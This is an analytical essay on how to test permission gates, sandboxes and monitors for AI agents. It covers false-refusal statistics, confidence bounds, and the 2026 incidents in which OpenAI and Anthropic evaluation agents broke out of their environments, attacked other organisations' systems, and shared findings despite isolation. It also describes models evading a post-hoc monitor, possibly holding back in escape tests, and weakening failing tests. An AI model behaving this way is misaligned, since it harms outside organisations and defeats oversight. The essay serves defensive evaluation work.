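Testing a gate only on forbidden requests can't distinguish a working gate from one that refuses everything. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) avoids this problem by testing both forbidden and permitted actions in an experiment on browser agents. In the forbidden case, a web page asks the agent to approve access that its task never mentioned. With the gate on, the agents sent the request in all 70 runs, and the gate rejected it every time. When the task did name the action, it went through in all 73 runs. Since the agents always sent the forbidden request, the rejections were due to the gate alone and not to the models' restraint.

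Two other studies show how a gate can be credited with stopping actions that would have failed without it. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested a gate that adds narrower rules to the permissions a host system has already granted. Of the gate's 1,473 refusals, 798 were for requests outside the host's permissions, so only 675 came from the new rules. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) leaves out attacks that could not have run on the machine even without a gate.

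The latter study counts "ask" decisions as allowed in tests where no person is present, on the cautious assumption that the agent might approve its own request. In a test of permitted work, the cautious choice is to count them as refused, because an unanswered request times out and the system refuses it.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can be disruptive. If a gate wrongly refuses 2 per cent of permitted calls, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a 50-call task is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Developers who lose work that often will look for a way around the gate.

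### What a clean result means

Suppose a gate blocks all of n forbidden attempts. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

ARYA's kernel refused 704 attempts, so the bound is 3/704, or about 0.43 per cent per attempt. The last column below gives the chance of at least one failure in 100 further attempts if the true failure rate equals the bound.

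| Clean attempts | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a failure in 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.3% | 99% |
| 704 | 0.43% | 35% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half, the bound for 704 attempts doubles to about 0.85 per cent. Testers can miss failures in practice. Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation runs for unauthorised access and later reported that the search had missed a set of runs containing another incident.

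The attempts also have to be independent, and repeating a request to a gate with fixed rules does not produce an independent attempt. If the 704 attempts had consisted of only ten kinds of request, the effective sample size would be ten, and the bound would be 26 per cent of the kinds an attacker might try.

Most importantly, the test attempts have to resemble what the agent will do later. If one request in a million gets past the gate, a test of 704 random requests has a 0.07 per cent chance of including one. But an agent looking for a fault can concentrate on whatever looks weak, and reuse the fault once it has found it.

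Agents can also share what they find. METR evaluates AI models, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents in the July incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to learn something useful to the group. The runs were therefore closer to one large search than to 1,200 separate attempts.

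The operator can't rely on the 0.43 per cent failure rate when an agent searches for faults. A better measure is how much effort attackers have spent on the gate without getting through. The tester records which model attacked the gate, for how long, and whether it could read the source code. If a strong model searches for 200 hours and finds nothing, the operator still can't calculate a probability of failure, but can compare that search with the time and ability a real agent would have. Anthropic recommends a version of this test to its evaluation partners. The model studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. If the model holds back, the test will make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

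The operator has to repeat this search whenever the model changes, and make a new list of paths whenever the agent gets a new tool. Simple tests of fixed rules stay valid, but a new model may try different things. In a reconstruction of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A new model could just as easily behave worse. Carlucci and colleagues note that monitors tuned to the old model can be out of date as soon as the new one arrives.

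### The incidents of 2026

In July, an OpenAI evaluation relied on a service that its agents were permitted to use being sound, but the service had previously unknown flaws. Anthropic and its partner assumed that the test environments for Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. In both cases, agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

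Detection failed as well as containment. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its three incidents to April, but the company found them only in late July. In August it found a fourth, from January. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

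Both companies report that better monitoring would have helped. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a separate monitor that reviews runs afterwards would have missed the most serious one, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A test of the controls should therefore include a staged alert, to see whether anyone stops the agent.

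Anthropic's first report also shows why one good outcome isn't enough evidence for an operator to count a model's restraint as a second safeguard. In that report, Anthropic noted with cautious optimism that its most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real. When the company later reran the model from points in that run, the model continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic now describes all the models' behaviour as partly an alignment failure and says it should not have made strong claims about what they believed.

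### Badly built controls or able agents

One explanation of these incidents is that the controls were badly built. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later tested a model on the same evaluation using ChatGPT's prompt and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The evaluation also depended on a service that many agents shared, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to keep such sharing to a minimum.

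The other explanation is that capable agents get past ordinary controls. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the flaws were unknown. After the company rebuilt the service in July, the agents regained internet access within days. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

Anthropic's incidents support only the first explanation. No barrier separated the models from the internet, so the incidents can't show whether a well-built one would have held. OpenAI's incident supports both explanations. The sandbox had an avoidable weakness, but it was probably no worse than many sandboxes that companies rely on every day, and finding the flaws took real skill. The distinction makes little practical difference to an operator with ordinary software and a small security team, because ordinary controls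 are what that operator has.

A fair test could show which explanation is right. Outside engineers would first build a sandbox to a published standard, with no shared services and several independent layers, and list every assumption it depends on. Agents of increasing ability would then try to escape. If the only escapes came from assumptions that nobody had checked, better engineering would solve the problem. If stronger agents kept breaking assumptions that competent people had checked, ordinary engineering would not be enough for those agents. The time between repairs would also be evidence, since it should grow if engineers are running out of flaws to fix and stay short if the agents can always find another.

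No such test has settled whether to rely on the controls. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's repairs were outside their scope. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

### How permissions widen over time

A system that passes every test can become less safe without any single failure. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to the permissions could pile up, staff could remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of pull requests could grow while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to get work done, so the controls that were supposed to back each other up weaken together.

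Wrong refusals add to this pressure, and products offer an easy way to relieve it. *AC4A* describes several ways to handle a missing permission. In the safest, the user grants it by hand. In the most convenient, called "YOLO", a model infers the missing permission and grants it automatically. *AC4A* says that this mode provides no security beyond a log. A developer who switches to it out of frustration may never switch back.

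Giving each exception an expiry date is a simple way to keep exceptions from accumulating. A team that grants one every two weeks has 26 after a year if none expires, but only about two active at a time if each lasts 30 days. Carlucci and colleagues also recommend tracking the number and age of exceptions, the delay between an alert and a response, and the volume of agents' pull requests relative to reviewers' capacity.

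Two of their other patterns affect the repair agent directly. An agent's code and tests become part of the repository, so after some months people may be judging its new work against a standard it helped write. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation before the code, and then check whether the code matches it instead of looking for other faults. Reading the code first would help.

Competition works on a larger scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, studied how society could lose control of AI systems. Because researchers know little about which abilities or motives would cause this, they concentrate on three things that people can control directly:

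- the deployment context, meaning what a system is for and where it runs;
- its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world;
- its permissions to use those affordances.

They recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, working out everything the affordance allows, and then using permissions to remove as much of that as possible. For example, the repair agent can run code, but the sandbox around its tests limits what that code can do.

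Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give future systems more access and ability. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some systems have enough of both to cause a loss of control if anything goes wrong. They think a failure would then be very likely at some point, because even a well-aligned system can malfunction.

The argument about pressure is plausible and fits what happens inside companies. The prediction of eventual failure depends on whether the risk keeps falling. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of failure over a century, but if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues don't estimate probabilities, so their argument supports limiting permissions but doesn't show that failure is nearly certain.

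### Judging the repair agent

For the invented repair agent, the list of paths has already exposed one serious fault, the build server that deploys from any branch. Suppose the company fixes this by running agents' branches on a separate server without deployment keys. It also makes the release agent wait for the maintainer's approval, and then carries out the tests. The results might support these judgements:

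| Unwanted effect | What prevents it | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent merges its change | Its token carries no right to merge | Proof about the permission rules, refused attempts with the real token | Holds while the rules stay the same |
| The agent's code deploys itself | The separate build server, the maintainer's approval | List of paths, a test branch that tries to deploy | Holds if the list is complete |
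| The agent reads secrets | The sandbox contains none, and the gateway keeps the token | A check before every run | Holds |
| Code escapes from the sandbox | Landlock, system-call filter, no network during tests | Wide public use, a long attack by a strong model | Probably holds, unless the kernel has an unknown flaw |
| The agent weakens the failing test | The developer approves the exact change | Bad changes planted among approval requests | Holds only if the developer pays attention |
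| The agent writes harmful code in a permitted file | The maintainer's review | Faults planted in pull requests | Weakest |

The company can rely most on the controls in the first three rows, because ordinary code makes the decision and a tester can check it directly. The sandbox is good enough for the company's own repository.

Most of the remaining risk is in the last row, and the company can estimate it. Suppose the agent makes 200 repairs a year, 1 per cent of them contain a serious fault, and the maintainer catches 80 per cent of the planted faults. The company should then expect 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4 serious faults a year to reach the main branch. That may be no worse than its human developers' record. Such an error would usually be what Stix and colleagues call a "deviation", a harmful event that people can contain fairly easily. In software that controls a power station, the same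 rate could be unacceptable.

On this evidence, the company could reasonably let the agent work unattended until it opens the pull request. It should not give the agent the right to merge, because that would remove the only check on the largest remaining risk. This judgement holds until the model, the tools or the permissions change. If a new model is much better at finding flaws in operating systems, the sandbox needs a new attack test before the agent runs unattended again.
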